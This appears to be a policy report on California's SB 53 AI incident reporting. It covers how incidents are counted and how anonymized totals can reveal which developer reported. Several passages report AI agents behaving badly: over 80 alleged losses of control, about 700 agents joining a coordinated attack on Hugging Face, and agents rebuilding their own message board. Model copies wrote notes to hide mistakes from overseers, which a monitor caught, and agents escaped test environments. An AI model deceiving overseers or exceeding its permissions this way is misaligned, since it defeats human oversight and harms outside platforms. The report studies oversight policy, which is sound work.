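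The largest figure comes from a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The Attorney General also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the state.

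The caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. California may therefore count more than 80 losses of control at one company in a lawsuit and none for the same company and year in its annual report. The two figures would be consistent, because the lawsuit's figure includes incidents in which nobody was hurt.

### Why the first total could be zero

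Few of the publicly known incidents from 2026 would clearly have to appear in the first report. Most involved computer systems, not injuries, so most could qualify only as deception, and Cal OES has already decided that the most prominent candidate does not qualify. A total of zero is therefore plausible even if every company obeyed the law.

That is not certain, though, because filing is confidential and requires little, so a company worried about a $1 million penalty might file in a doubtful case to be safe. Some less dramatic incidents also fit the deception category better than the Hugging Face attack does. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that, during training, wrote notes instructing later stages of their own work to conceal mistakes. One note included the advice to "be transparent only if asked". A monitor that checked 20% of samples caught the behavior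 six weeks later. The deception occurred outside any test designed to provoke it and seems to have been aimed at the people overseeing the model. A developer could still argue that hiding mistakes does not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Developers may also have filed on events that they never announced, which would add to the total.

### One incident or several

Even when everyone agrees that an event qualifies, the total depends on what counts as one incident. SB 53 refers to "a critical safety incident" without specifying where one ends and the next begins. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of AI incident reporting, along with whether to count a recurring failure once or each time it happens.

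The Hugging Face attack shows how far the answers can differ. So does a set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in late July. The institute deliberately gave agents internet access and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Neither event is known to qualify under SB 53, but suppose that both did:

| What counts as one incident | Hugging Face attack | UK tests |
|---|---|---|
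| The whole event | 1 | 1 |
| Each developer whose models were involved | 1 | 2 |
| Each model involved | 2 | 2 |
| Each test run in which an agent misbehaved | Not available | 10 |
| Each agent, or each unsanctioned action | About 700 agents | 19 actions |

For their own study, Lemieux and Abouzeid counted one incident for each departure from a rule by one agent or one coordinated group of agents. The Hugging Face attack therefore counts as one incident, while Anthropic's cases count as four because each involved one agent working alone. This method is sensible, since 700 agents acting together are more like one burglary by a gang than 700 burglaries. But it gives a company with four agents that each broke a rule alone four times as many incidents as a company with one coordinated attack by hundreds of agents.

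The count can also depend on how events are divided in time. OpenAI's agents had been communicating since May. The system they used failed on July 4, which erased their message board, and they set up another on July 8. One could count this as a single incident lasting months or as two incidents separated by the outage.

Without a rule from Cal OES, each developer will decide for itself what counts as one incident when it files. Companies that want a low total have a reason to combine related events in one filing, and the statutory form makes this easy because it requires a single date and a short statement. Cal OES would then have to decide whether to split the filing. It also has to match filings that describe the same event. If Hugging Face had filed as a member of the public and OpenAI had filed as the developer, Cal OES would have received two filings about one attack.

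Cal OES could avoid most of the confusion by publishing its counting rule and, alongside the total, a rough measure of the incidents' size, such as how many involved more than one agent. Readers could then tell a year with one small deception from a year with one attack by hundreds of agents.

### Proposals to widen reporting

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face attack they publicly called for California to strengthen SB 53, according to Mission Local. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including ones like the recent hackings, CalMatters reported.

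The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 18 and proposes expanded reporting and a 48-hour limit. It also calls for mandatory independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Arnold and Llerena had offered a more detailed plan in July. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. More generally, they would base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's security. They would also let regulators adjust the criteria and demand more detail than a date and a short summary.

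If California removed the injury requirement and each of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control qualified, that company alone could raise the annual total from zero to over 80. The increase would reflect the new definition, not a more dangerous year. Cal OES would also have to review every filing and might struggle to pick out the serious cases, which is the best argument for keeping some threshold. The agency's statement that SB 53 should not cover every cybersecurity incident also supports a threshold, although it was defending the current law, not responding to the November proposals.

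Arnold and Llerena accept that wider reporting is more burdensome, and suggest light requirements for most incidents and demanding ones only for the most serious. They also warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for assessments.

The proposed 48-hour limit fits awkwardly with their advice. They argue that only a small subset of incidents needs a rapid response, and that events like the Hugging Face attack could allow a slower schedule. A short notice could come first, with a full account after the company has dealt with the problem. Events in 2026 support them on the quality of early information. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had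 said they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion. A filing made within 48 hours would often contain a first guess at the cause.

A quick notice can be useful even if it is wrong about the cause. OpenAI told the public about its role one day after connecting its agents to the attack, so 48 hours is evidently enough time for a basic notice. If California adopts the shorter, 48-hour limit, it would make sense to require a follow-up filing as well. Otherwise, Cal OES could end up counting incidents by their earliest and least reliable descriptions.

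Some politicians object to any state regulation of AI. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that it would be better to regulate AI at the federal level. His objection is more about who should receive incident reports than which events they should cover, and SB 53 already accommodates it through its federal route. Early reactions to the November report were more favorable. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law, according to CalMatters. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer welcomed the report's attention to issues such as independent evaluation, though he did not address the reporting proposals in his quoted remarks.

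CalMatters reported that legislators could propose new bills when they returned to Sacramento on December 7, 2026. The first annual report is due less than four weeks later, and the incidents it covers will have been reported under the existing definition.

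## Whether readers can tell which developer reported

Leaving a company's name out of the annual report protects the company only if several others could have been responsible, and few companies train models large enough for SB 53 to cover. Shortly before the law took effect, CalMatters reported that Cal OES would anonymize the report, so the public would not know which AI models pose a threat. That is probably true for someone who reads only a single total, but much less certain for a rival developer, which knows its own filings, or for a journalist who has followed the incidents of 2026.

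### How many developers could report

SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish a list of the developers the law covers, so outsiders have to estimate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article says that no current model exceeds 10^26 operations. That is hard to reconcile with its count, because a company becomes a frontier developer only by training, or starting to train, a model above that threshold. The statement also appears to be wrong, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, passed the threshold.

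Published safety frameworks offer another way to count. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version from the twelve developers that have issued one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Most of them first did so before SB 53 became law, so having a framework does not prove that a company is covered. For some companies there is better evidence:

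- Anthropic names its Frontier Compliance Framework, first issued in December 2025, as its framework for complying with SB 53.
- xAI replaced its risk management framework with a "frontier artificial intelligence" framework on December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect.
- The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI responded that the group had misread its framework, according to Fortune (2026).
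- Microsoft changed its framework reviews from every six months to at least every twelve, citing "regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a yearly review, although Microsoft may have had another law in mind.

Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks in April 2026, and Brookings counts both as covered. That makes six likely candidates. Amazon and NVIDIA easily meet the revenue test, but their frameworks from early 2025 do not show that either has trained a model above the computing threshold.

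Smaller frontier developers are harder to find because only large ones have to publish a framework. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But that report is due when the developer releases a model, and the developer may have to report incidents before then.

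Estimates of the number of models do not establish how many developers there are either, because one developer can train several models. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. The projection leaves out unannounced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028, which could come from more developers or mostly from the same companies. Epoch AI's first estimates of who uses the world's AI chips, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), covered five leading frontier developers.

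How California applies the law could also change the pool. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list which companies to cover as one of the choices the state faces early in implementation.

Six is a reasonable working estimate for the first report, though five to twelve is plausible. The examples below use up to five fictional developers: Larkspur, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dune.

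### What a reader could learn

A reader might learn from the report that a particular company had an incident, which is the most obvious thing anonymization is meant to prevent. A reader who already knows that a company had incidents might learn how many. If an incident is already public, the report might add a new fact about it, such as that Cal OES counted it as deception.

A report can reveal which developers had incidents without revealing how many each had. For example, if it gave a total of eight incidents and showed that all five covered developers contributed, readers would know that each developer had at least one incident, but not the exact number.

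SB 53 does not distinguish between these kinds of disclosure. The Assembly committee that added the annual report expected it not to reveal which developer an incident concerned, so it is unclear whether Cal OES may add facts about an event that the developer has already made public. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the reporting portal, Cal OES tells developers they can file confidentially but does not explain how it will anonymize what it publishes.

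### Subtraction

Suppose that Larkspur and Alder are the only two developers covered, and the annual report gives a total of three incidents.

| Developer | Incidents it filed | What it can work out from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur | 1 | Alder filed 2 |
| Alder | 2 | Larkspur filed 1 |

Each company can work out the other's exact count by subtracting its own from the total. An outsider who knows only the total is left with four possibilities, because Larkspur could have filed zero, one, two or three reports.

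Having more developers makes it harder to tell which one reported. Three incidents could be divided among five developers in 35 ways. Larkspur knows that it filed one of the three, which leaves 10 ways to divide the other two among its four rivals. It can tell that at least one rival had an incident, but not which one.

Public statements can undo this protection. If Birch, Cedar and Dune each tell a journalist that they reported nothing, Larkspur again knows that Alder reported two incidents. An outsider who believes the statements is back to four possibilities. Companies can also share their counts with each other. If Larkspur and Alder do this, they can work out how many incidents the other three reported in total.

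Subtraction works only if a developer knows how Cal OES counted its filings. The agency might have split one filing into two incidents, or it might still be reviewing the filing. It might also have added an incident that a member of the public reported. Larkspur would then subtract the wrong number or misread what was left.

Cal OES would remove much of this accidental protection if it published its counting rule and cutoff date. It should publish them anyway, but it needs to consider the lost protection when deciding what else to publish.

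### When one developer has most of the incidents

A competitor can learn a lot about another developer's incident count without learning the exact number. Suppose that Alder has 10 incidents, Larkspur has 3 and Birch has 1, and the report gives the total of 14. Larkspur can subtract its own 3 and know that Alder has at most 11, one more than the true number. If Larkspur also knows that Birch had at least one incident, it can lower the limit to 10, which is Alder's actual count.

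Statistical agencies have long faced this problem with business data. For example, a table of sales by industry and county can reveal the sales of a company that dominates its local market. Many agencies test for this risk with the p-percent rule, which treats a figure as unsafe if one contributor could use it to estimate another's value to within p percent, where p is a threshold the agency chooses.

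The agency only has to check how well the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest. No other contributor can get proportionally closer to a rival's value. If T is the total, x1 the largest contribution and x2 the second-largest, the second-largest contributor's estimate is T − x2. That is too high by T − x2 − x1, the combined contributions of everyone else. The figure is unsafe if

T − x2 − x1 < (p/100) × x1

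In the example, the left side is 14 − 3 − 10 = 1. If p is 20, the right side is 2, so the total is unsafe. If p is 5, the right side is 0.5 and the total passes. Agencies choose p by judgment and often keep it secret, because knowing it can help someone make a better estimate.

The following table applies the rule with p set at 20.

| Contributions | Total | Second-largest contributor's estimate of the largest | Error | Result |
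|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 1 | 14 | 11 | 10% | Unsafe |
| 5, 5, 4 | 14 | 9 | 80% | Safe |
| 10, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 13 | 30% | Safe |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | 0% | Unsafe |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 100% | Safe |

Two of these cases have a total of 14, but only one is safe, so Cal OES cannot judge the risk from the total alone. Any total above zero that comes from only one or two developers is unsafe whatever the value of p, because there are no other developers' incidents to make the estimate less accurate. If the total in the first report isn't zero, it may well come from only one or two developers.

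The p-percent rule can overstate the risk for incident counts, though. It assumes that contributors know which company is the largest, which is reasonable for sales but often not for incidents. If the total is one incident, reported by Alder, the rule marks the total as unsafe, even though each of Alder's four rivals learns only that one of the other four companies had an incident. The rule can also understate the risk, because it does not allow for a reader who has inside information about several companies.

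One developer would be more likely to dominate the published total if the Legislature widened the definition of a critical safety incident. If all of the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI counted, and the other developers had only a handful of incidents between them, OpenAI would account for nearly the entire total, and most informed readers would recognize that.

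### Linking an entry to a public event

Someone with no filings can identify a developer by matching an anonymous entry to information published elsewhere. If Cal OES broke down its total by the four kinds of incident, the four quarters of the year and whether incidents involved internal use, the table would have 32 cells. With six incidents, at least 26 cells would be empty, and most of the others would probably contain a single incident.

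Here are three entries from an invented report, with the public events that fit them.

| Entry | Public events that fit | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One deception, January–March, internal use | Larkspur described a coding agent that disguised its commands in February | Larkspur |
| One loss of control, April–June, no internal use | News stories reported one injury involving an Alder agent and another involving a Birch agent | Alder or Birch |
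| One deception, July–September, no internal use | None | No conclusion yet |

Larkspur might have described its agent in a system card, a document a developer publishes with a new model to explain the model's abilities, safety tests and risks. Anthropic has issued system cards for years, and SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. A company could identify itself by accident if it discusses an event in its own documents and Cal OES includes the same event in an anonymous table.

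The entry with no match could become identifiable later if a lawsuit or a former employee reveals that Cedar's model deceived the company in August. Cal OES cannot withdraw a table that people have already downloaded.

Readers of the first report will have many public events to compare it with. In November, the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Matching is harder when several similar events may fit the same entry, but one unusual detail can still identify the event. If Cal OES had counted the Hugging Face attack and mentioned that hundreds of agents took part, readers could have identified the company without being given its name.

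Even a good match with a known event doesn't prove which developer reported. The loss of control in the table might have happened at Dune, which never made it public. If so, a reader who considers only known events would wrongly choose between Alder and Birch.

### Comparing one release with another

Comparing two releases can reveal something even when each one protects developers on its own. Suppose these three figures all concern incidents that happened in 2027.

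| Release | Developers covered | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's January 2028 report | All five | 4 |
| California's revised figure, January 2029 | All five | 5 |
| A New York report | All except Dune | 3 |

The increase from four to five shows that Cal OES added an incident after the first report, probably because it had not finished reviewing the filing. If Larkspur had announced in December 2027 that it was reporting an incident, readers would have good reason to think the added incident was Larkspur's.

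The New York figure suggests that Dune had two incidents, because Dune is the only developer missing from it and the difference between three and five is two. That conclusion depends on the other four developers reporting the same incidents to both states, and on the states counting them the same way. It also depends on New York publishing a total, which it may not.

Readers can also infer how many incidents a developer reported from a change in who reports. If Alder starts reporting under an equivalent federal rule instead and California's total falls from six to two, readers may guess that Alder used to report about four incidents a year. This is weaker evidence than a comparison covering the same period, because the other companies' counts may have changed too.

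Before publishing a figure, Cal OES needs to check it against earlier reports and anything other governments have released, though it cannot check against what those governments will release later.

### Why five companies offer less cover than thousands of people

k-anonymity is a common way to measure how well data hide someone's identity. The computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced it in 1998 for records about people. A data set is k-anonymous if each record has the same identifying details as at least k − 1 others. Suppose a hospital releases records showing each patient's age group, sex and district, and k is 5. Someone who knows those details about a neighbor will find at least five matching records and cannot tell which one is the neighbor's.

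Five matching hospital records normally belong to five patients, but five matching incidents could all come from Alder. Cal OES would therefore need to count the developers that could have reported the incidents in an entry, not the incidents themselves. With five developers, k cannot exceed 5.

Even if any of the five developers could have filed the report, they are easier to investigate than patients. A journalist can list all five and contact each of them in an afternoon, whereas a reader trying to identify a patient may not know who lives in the district or who went to the hospital. If three developers credibly deny having had an incident, only two candidates remain, while ruling out three people from a group of 5,000 would leave 4,997.

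The five companies are also unlikely to be equally likely sources of an incident. Suppose that the report includes one incident, and that Alder was six times as likely as each of its rivals to have been responsible because it runs many more agents. The chance that the incident was Alder's is then 6 in 10, or 60%, rather than the 20% a reader would get by treating the companies as equal.

k-anonymity also fails to hide a fact that everyone in the group shares. If the report mentions that all five developers had incidents, nobody needs to match any records to know that Dune had one.

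### What a total of zero reveals

If the total is zero, readers know that every developer had zero counted incidents. The p-percent rule does not flag this total, because both sides of the test are zero and zero is not less than zero.

Most developers would be happy for the public to know that Cal OES counted none of their incidents. But if Larkspur had already described its deceptive coding agent in public, a total of zero would show that Cal OES had not counted that incident, and people could reasonably ask whether Larkspur had failed to report it. Larkspur might have an innocent explanation, such as an unfinished review.

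A zero in one category also reveals every developer's count for that category. If the report includes six incidents but none under "loss of control", readers know that no developer reported a loss-of-control incident.

### Blaming the wrong company

Readers may also confidently attribute a report to the wrong developer. In July 2026, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. Meta has since done so too, but readers still associate such incidents with only a few companies.

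Suppose the first report includes one deception incident without further detail. Many readers will think of a company they have already heard about. If the incident happened at a company that had not disclosed it, they will blame a more open competitor. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies his group had studied report incidents regularly. Readers could therefore repeatedly suspect the same few companies.

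A company wrongly thought to have filed a report has no easy way to correct the mistake. It can deny filing, but outsiders cannot check because the filings are exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES could confirm the denial, but that would narrow down which companies could have filed. If four of the five companies truthfully deny filing, they expose the fifth without naming it.

Adding detail to an entry can protect uninvolved companies, but it also makes the responsible one easier to identify, so Cal OES cannot fully protect both. It also has to consider future disclosure, since a company that expects people to blame it for every anonymous incident may tell the public less. The company might instead publish a complete list of its own incidents so that people can't blame it for others, but that takes more courage than keeping quiet.

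### Competitors, journalists and the general public

How well anonymity works depends on what the reader already knows. These are rough judgments for a pool of about five developers.

| What Cal OES publishes | Competitor | Journalist | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total of zero | Knows every developer's count | Knows every developer's count | Knows every developer's count |
| A small total with no breakdown | Knows its rivals' combined count, if it knows how Cal OES counted its own filings | Needs denials or a source | Usually cannot identify anyone |
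| A breakdown by kind, quarter and internal use | Can often identify a developer | Can often identify one if a public event fits | Depends on news coverage |
| A detailed account of one incident | Can probably identify the developer | Can probably identify the developer | Will probably learn the name from the news |

Competitors are best placed to tell which developer reported because they know how many incidents they reported themselves. They also employ people who understand how rival models behave and may have worked on them. The field is small enough that three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES. Even if nobody leaks a filing, a competitor may need very little extra information to recognize an incident. Anonymity is likely to hold against competitors if the report gives only a total and several other companies could plausibly have contributed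 to it, but it fails if only one other company could have.

Journalists start with less information than competitors, but they can question every company, compare the answers and publish what they find. A developer that is anonymous in January may be publicly known by February, even if most people never read the report. CalMatters' expectation is therefore reasonable if the report gives only a total above zero, but too optimistic if it gives a detailed breakdown or describes a single incident.

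Anonymity matters much less when a developer has already disclosed the event. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack, so leaving its name out of an account of the attack would protect very little. Cal OES could describe such an event in more detail without identifying anyone new, as long as it left out details that would compromise security or trade secrets.

However, a company that has disclosed some incidents may have others that are not public. If California's allegations are right, OpenAI has over 50 undisclosed losses of control, which outsiders could not easily match to entries in the report. The report could also reveal something the company had disputed about an incident it had disclosed. If Cal OES counted a known incident as deception, readers would learn that the state believed both that the model had deceived its developer and that the incident demonstrated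 a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

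## Ways to protect identity and what each costs

Most steps that make a developer harder to identify also remove or distort something readers want to know. Suppose that in one year Cal OES reviews four incidents from three of the five fictional developers. Its confidential record looks like this.

| Month | Developer | Kind | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Larkspur | Deception | Yes |
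| May | Alder | Loss of control, one person injured | No |
| August | Alder | Deception | Yes |
| October | Birch | Deception | No |

### Removing names

The least Cal OES can do is delete the developers' names.

| Month | Kind | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| February | Deception | Yes |
| May | Loss of control, one person injured | No |
| August | Deception | Yes |
| October | Deception | No |

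Leaving out developers' names protects them only from readers who know nothing beyond the report. If a newspaper covered the injury in May, anyone who remembers the story can identify Alder. Readers also can't compare developers or tell whether the four incidents came from four companies or one.

Cal OES could restore some of that by using code letters, but this would create a new risk. If Alder were "Developer B" in both May and August, a reader who recognized the May injury would also be able to link Alder to the August deception, which nobody had made public.

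The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), a guide for US government agencies also known as Working Paper 22, calls removing identifiers "an obvious first step". CalHHS's *Data De-Identification Guidelines (DDG)* (2025), written for departments of the California Health and Human Services Agency, warns that individual records, even without names, carry more risk than totals, and recommends judging each release separately. A list with one line per incident is therefore a poor choice for a pool of five companies.

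### Merging kinds and widening periods

Cal OES could publish counts in categories broad enough to cover several developers each. Federal agencies often treat a figure as sensitive if too few respondents contributed to it. Some require at least three respondents and others at least five, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology. Here are the invented year's figures at different levels of detail, with quarters and half-years running from left to right.

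| Version | Figures in the report | Fewest developers behind any figure above zero |
|---|---|---|
| By kind and quarter | Deception 1, 0, 1, 1; loss of control 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| By quarter only | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| By half-year only | 2, 2 | 2 |
| By kind only | Deception 3; loss of control 1 | 1 |
| One total for the year | 4 | 3 |

Only the single total meets a threshold of three developers. It protects Alder by keeping readers from learning whether the state counted the injury in May, but it omits the dates and kinds of the incidents. The missing kinds are the more serious loss because readers can no longer tell whether anyone was hurt. The dates matter less in a single report, though trends are harder to test without them.

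Merging categories helps only if it brings in other developers' incidents. If Cal OES combined compromised weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control into one category for incidents that caused harm, that category would still contain only Alder's one incident, because the other two kinds have no incidents. The federal guide gives a similar example, in which every Social Security recipient in one small county got between $40 and $59 a month. Combining that county with a neighboring one widened the range only to $40–79, which was still too precise under the agency's rules. Pairing each small county with a larger one solved the problem.

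The Social Security Administration also prohibits tables in which one cell equals its row or column total, because readers could then infer that everyone in the group has the same characteristic. Every nonzero cell in the quarterly version above breaks this rule.

### Suppressing small cells

Suppression keeps the categories but withholds figures that are too revealing. The table below uses a threshold of three developers for the first two attempts and a minimum count of 11 for the last.

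| Kind | True count | Withhold the small cell | Withhold a second cell | Minimum count of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 1 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Deception | 3 | 3 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | Withheld |

The first attempt fails because anyone can recover the withheld count by subtracting three from four. Cal OES therefore has to withhold another cell, a step called complementary suppression. Zeros are a poor choice because readers can often guess them, and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology advises against withholding them for this purpose. Cal OES must therefore withhold the deception count, even though three developers contributed to it and it was safe to publish by itself.

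After the second attempt, readers know that the two withheld counts add up to four and that neither is zero, so there could have been one, two or three loss-of-control incidents. This hides the exact number, but readers still know there was at least one. They also no longer know that most of the incidents were deception.

Labels that explain why a cell was withheld can reveal its value. Suppose that Cal OES marks loss of control as "too few developers" and deception as "withheld to protect another cell". Readers can infer from the second label that deception met the threshold, so at least three developers had at least one incident each. Since the total is four and loss of control isn't zero, deception must be three and loss of control must be one. CalHHS advises against revealing why a cell is missing when the reason would expose its value. But it also suggests separate symbols for the two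 reasons in the same guidelines, so an agency that copied the symbols without reading the warning could reveal the values it meant to withhold.

Larger tables are harder to protect. The federal guide shows an invented table of children by county and parental education in which six of 16 cells are too small to publish. One attempt to protect them withholds nine cells, with at least two in every affected row and column, but adding two rows and subtracting two columns still reveals that one hidden value is exactly 1. Withholding a different set of nine cells is secure. The guide therefore treats an audit of the finished table as essential whenever an agency uses suppression. An analyst could audit a table as small as Cal OES's by listing every combination of counts that fits the published figures.

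A minimum count of 11 would remove every number except the zeros. Such minimums are common in American health statistics. Duke's *Cell Size Suppression Requirements*, a guide for health researchers, lists Medicare data among the datasets for which researchers must withhold counts from 1 to 10 but may show zeros. If Cal OES did the same, legislators could narrow the number of incidents only to between two and ten.

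However, CalHHS uses 11 only as a first check. A table that fails goes on to a scoring system, which adds points for small counts, small populations and fine detail. A score of 13 or more calls for masking or a documented reason why the risk is acceptable. The system is for data about people, but it gives an interesting result here:

- The total of four gets 7 points for a count below 11 and 7 for the smallest population category. It gets none for covering one year. It loses 3 because the report has no further breakdown and its smallest count is at least three. The score is 11, so Cal OES could publish it.
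- Counts by kind get 1 point for the added variable instead of losing 3. The score is 15, before any points for the kinds themselves, so Cal OES would have to mask the small counts.

Anyone who treated 11 as an automatic minimum would therefore withhold a total that the guidelines' scoring would allow them to release. The scoring fits this case only roughly, though, because its smallest population category is 4,000 people or fewer and Cal OES has about five companies.

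### Pooling several years

Cal OES could wait until it has enough incidents to publish a breakdown. Suppose two incidents occur next year and five the year after.

| Kind | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

If the three losses of control happened at three different developers, the pooled breakdown meets the threshold. Readers learn how the incidents divide between the two kinds, but the first year's incidents may be almost three years old by then. AI models change so quickly that the breakdown may be mostly of historical interest.

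Pooling years can't replace the annual report, which must cover incidents reviewed since the previous one. The second year is a problem because its two incidents can come from at most two developers. If Cal OES publishes the pooled total and exact totals for the other years, readers can calculate the second year's total (11 − 4 − 5 = 2), even if Cal OES withholds it or gives only a range.

Overlapping periods can also reveal a single year's count. If Cal OES published deception counts for years 1 to 3 and then for years 2 to 4, the difference between them would equal year 4's count minus year 1's, so anyone who knew year 1's count could calculate year 4's. Three-year blocks that don't overlap avoid this, but readers would wait longer for each breakdown. Pooling also can't protect identities in the first report, because there are no earlier years to add.

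### Rounding

Rounding lets Cal OES fill every cell without giving exact values. In random rounding to multiples of five, the agency rounds each count up with probability r/5, where r is the remainder after dividing by five, and down otherwise. A count of four has an 80% chance of becoming five and a 20% chance of becoming zero. The errors average out over many tables, but a reader of the annual report sees only one table a year.

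| Kind | True count | Random rounding | Controlled rounding | Adjustment to 0 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Deception | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Each of the last three columns shows one possible result. The randomly rounded column has about a 26% chance (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8), and it shows a total of five incidents but zero in every category. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology notes that such a table "looks as if the agency cannot add". Controlled rounding fixes this by choosing rounded values that add up, but the result here still adds two deception incidents that never happened and hides the only loss-of-control incident.

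The last column uses controlled tabular adjustment, which changes each sensitive count to zero or three and then recalculates the totals. This method can leave the deception count as it is, but it must report Alder's one loss-of-control incident as either zero or three.

All three methods make subtraction less useful. If Larkspur knows that Cal OES randomly rounded the total to a multiple of five, a published total of five means only that the true total is between one and nine. After subtracting its own incident, Larkspur knows that its rivals had between zero and eight. Legislators face almost the same uncertainty, which is a serious drawback when the numbers being hidden are so small.

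### Adding random noise

Differential privacy measures how much protection random noise provides. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. It requires that a published result be almost as likely whether or not the data include any particular contribution.

Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ by one contribution, and let M be the random process that produces the published figure. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

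Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 1, including a particular incident in the data can make a result at most 2.7 times more or less likely. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the incident was in the data could become at most 73% sure of it from the published figure.

For a count, the standard method is the Laplace mechanism:

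1. Decide what to protect, and find the most that adding or removing it could change the count. This is the sensitivity, Δ.
2. Set b = Δ/ε.
3. Draw a random number x from the Laplace distribution, whose density is (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), and add it to the count.

The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b. If Cal OES protects a single incident, Δ is 1, and at ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4. But a developer may have several incidents. To protect a developer with up to three, Δ must be 3, which raises the standard deviation to about 4.2, more than the true total of four.

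The next table shows what readers might see if Cal OES rounded the noisy figure to a whole number and published negative results as zero.

| What the report shows | Protecting one incident | Protecting a developer with up to three |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly four, the true total | 39% | 15% |
| Three, four or five | 78% | 39% |
| Zero | 1.5% | 16% |
| Eight or more | 1.5% | 16% |
| At least one incident in a category that is really empty | 30% | 42% |

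The last row is the most worrying because a report with noise in every category could easily show a catastrophe that never happened. A footnote explaining the noise would do little to calm people who saw the headline.

The weaker option, which protects one incident at a time, doesn't protect a developer very well either. If Alder had three incidents, the guarantee for Alder as a whole would be e³, or about 20, and a reader's belief could rise from 50% to 95%. The stronger option needs a cap on how many incidents count per developer. With a cap of three, a developer with 80 incidents would count as having three, so the report would conceal the year that legislators most needed to hear about.

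Cal OES would have to publish each noisy figure only once. If it released the same count repeatedly with new noise, readers could average the results and recover the true number.

Noise works much better for large business figures than for small incident counts. The federal guide describes how the Census Bureau changes each company's data by a small percentage before adding them up. Changing $50 million in sales by 10% hides the exact amount without making the total useless, but changing two incidents by 10% gives 2.2, which anyone would read as two.

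For a year with four incidents, the plain total is therefore better than any rounded or noisy version. It is exact, and it comes from three developers. It also passes the p-percent test at p = 20, which requires that any estimate of a developer's count be off by at least 20%. Larkspur or Birch could subtract its own single incident and estimate that Alder had at most three, which is 50% above the true number of two.

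### Whether official guidance applies to Cal OES

Neither set of guidelines binds Cal OES. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology wrote its guide for federal agencies and their contractors, and has since replaced it with an online Data Protection Toolkit. CalHHS wrote for its own departments, which don't include Cal OES. California could make a method binding, as it has for users of a health database. The California Code of Regulations' *Restrictions for Public Data Products* require them to follow specific sections of the 2016 edition of the CalHHS guidelines when they publish totals.

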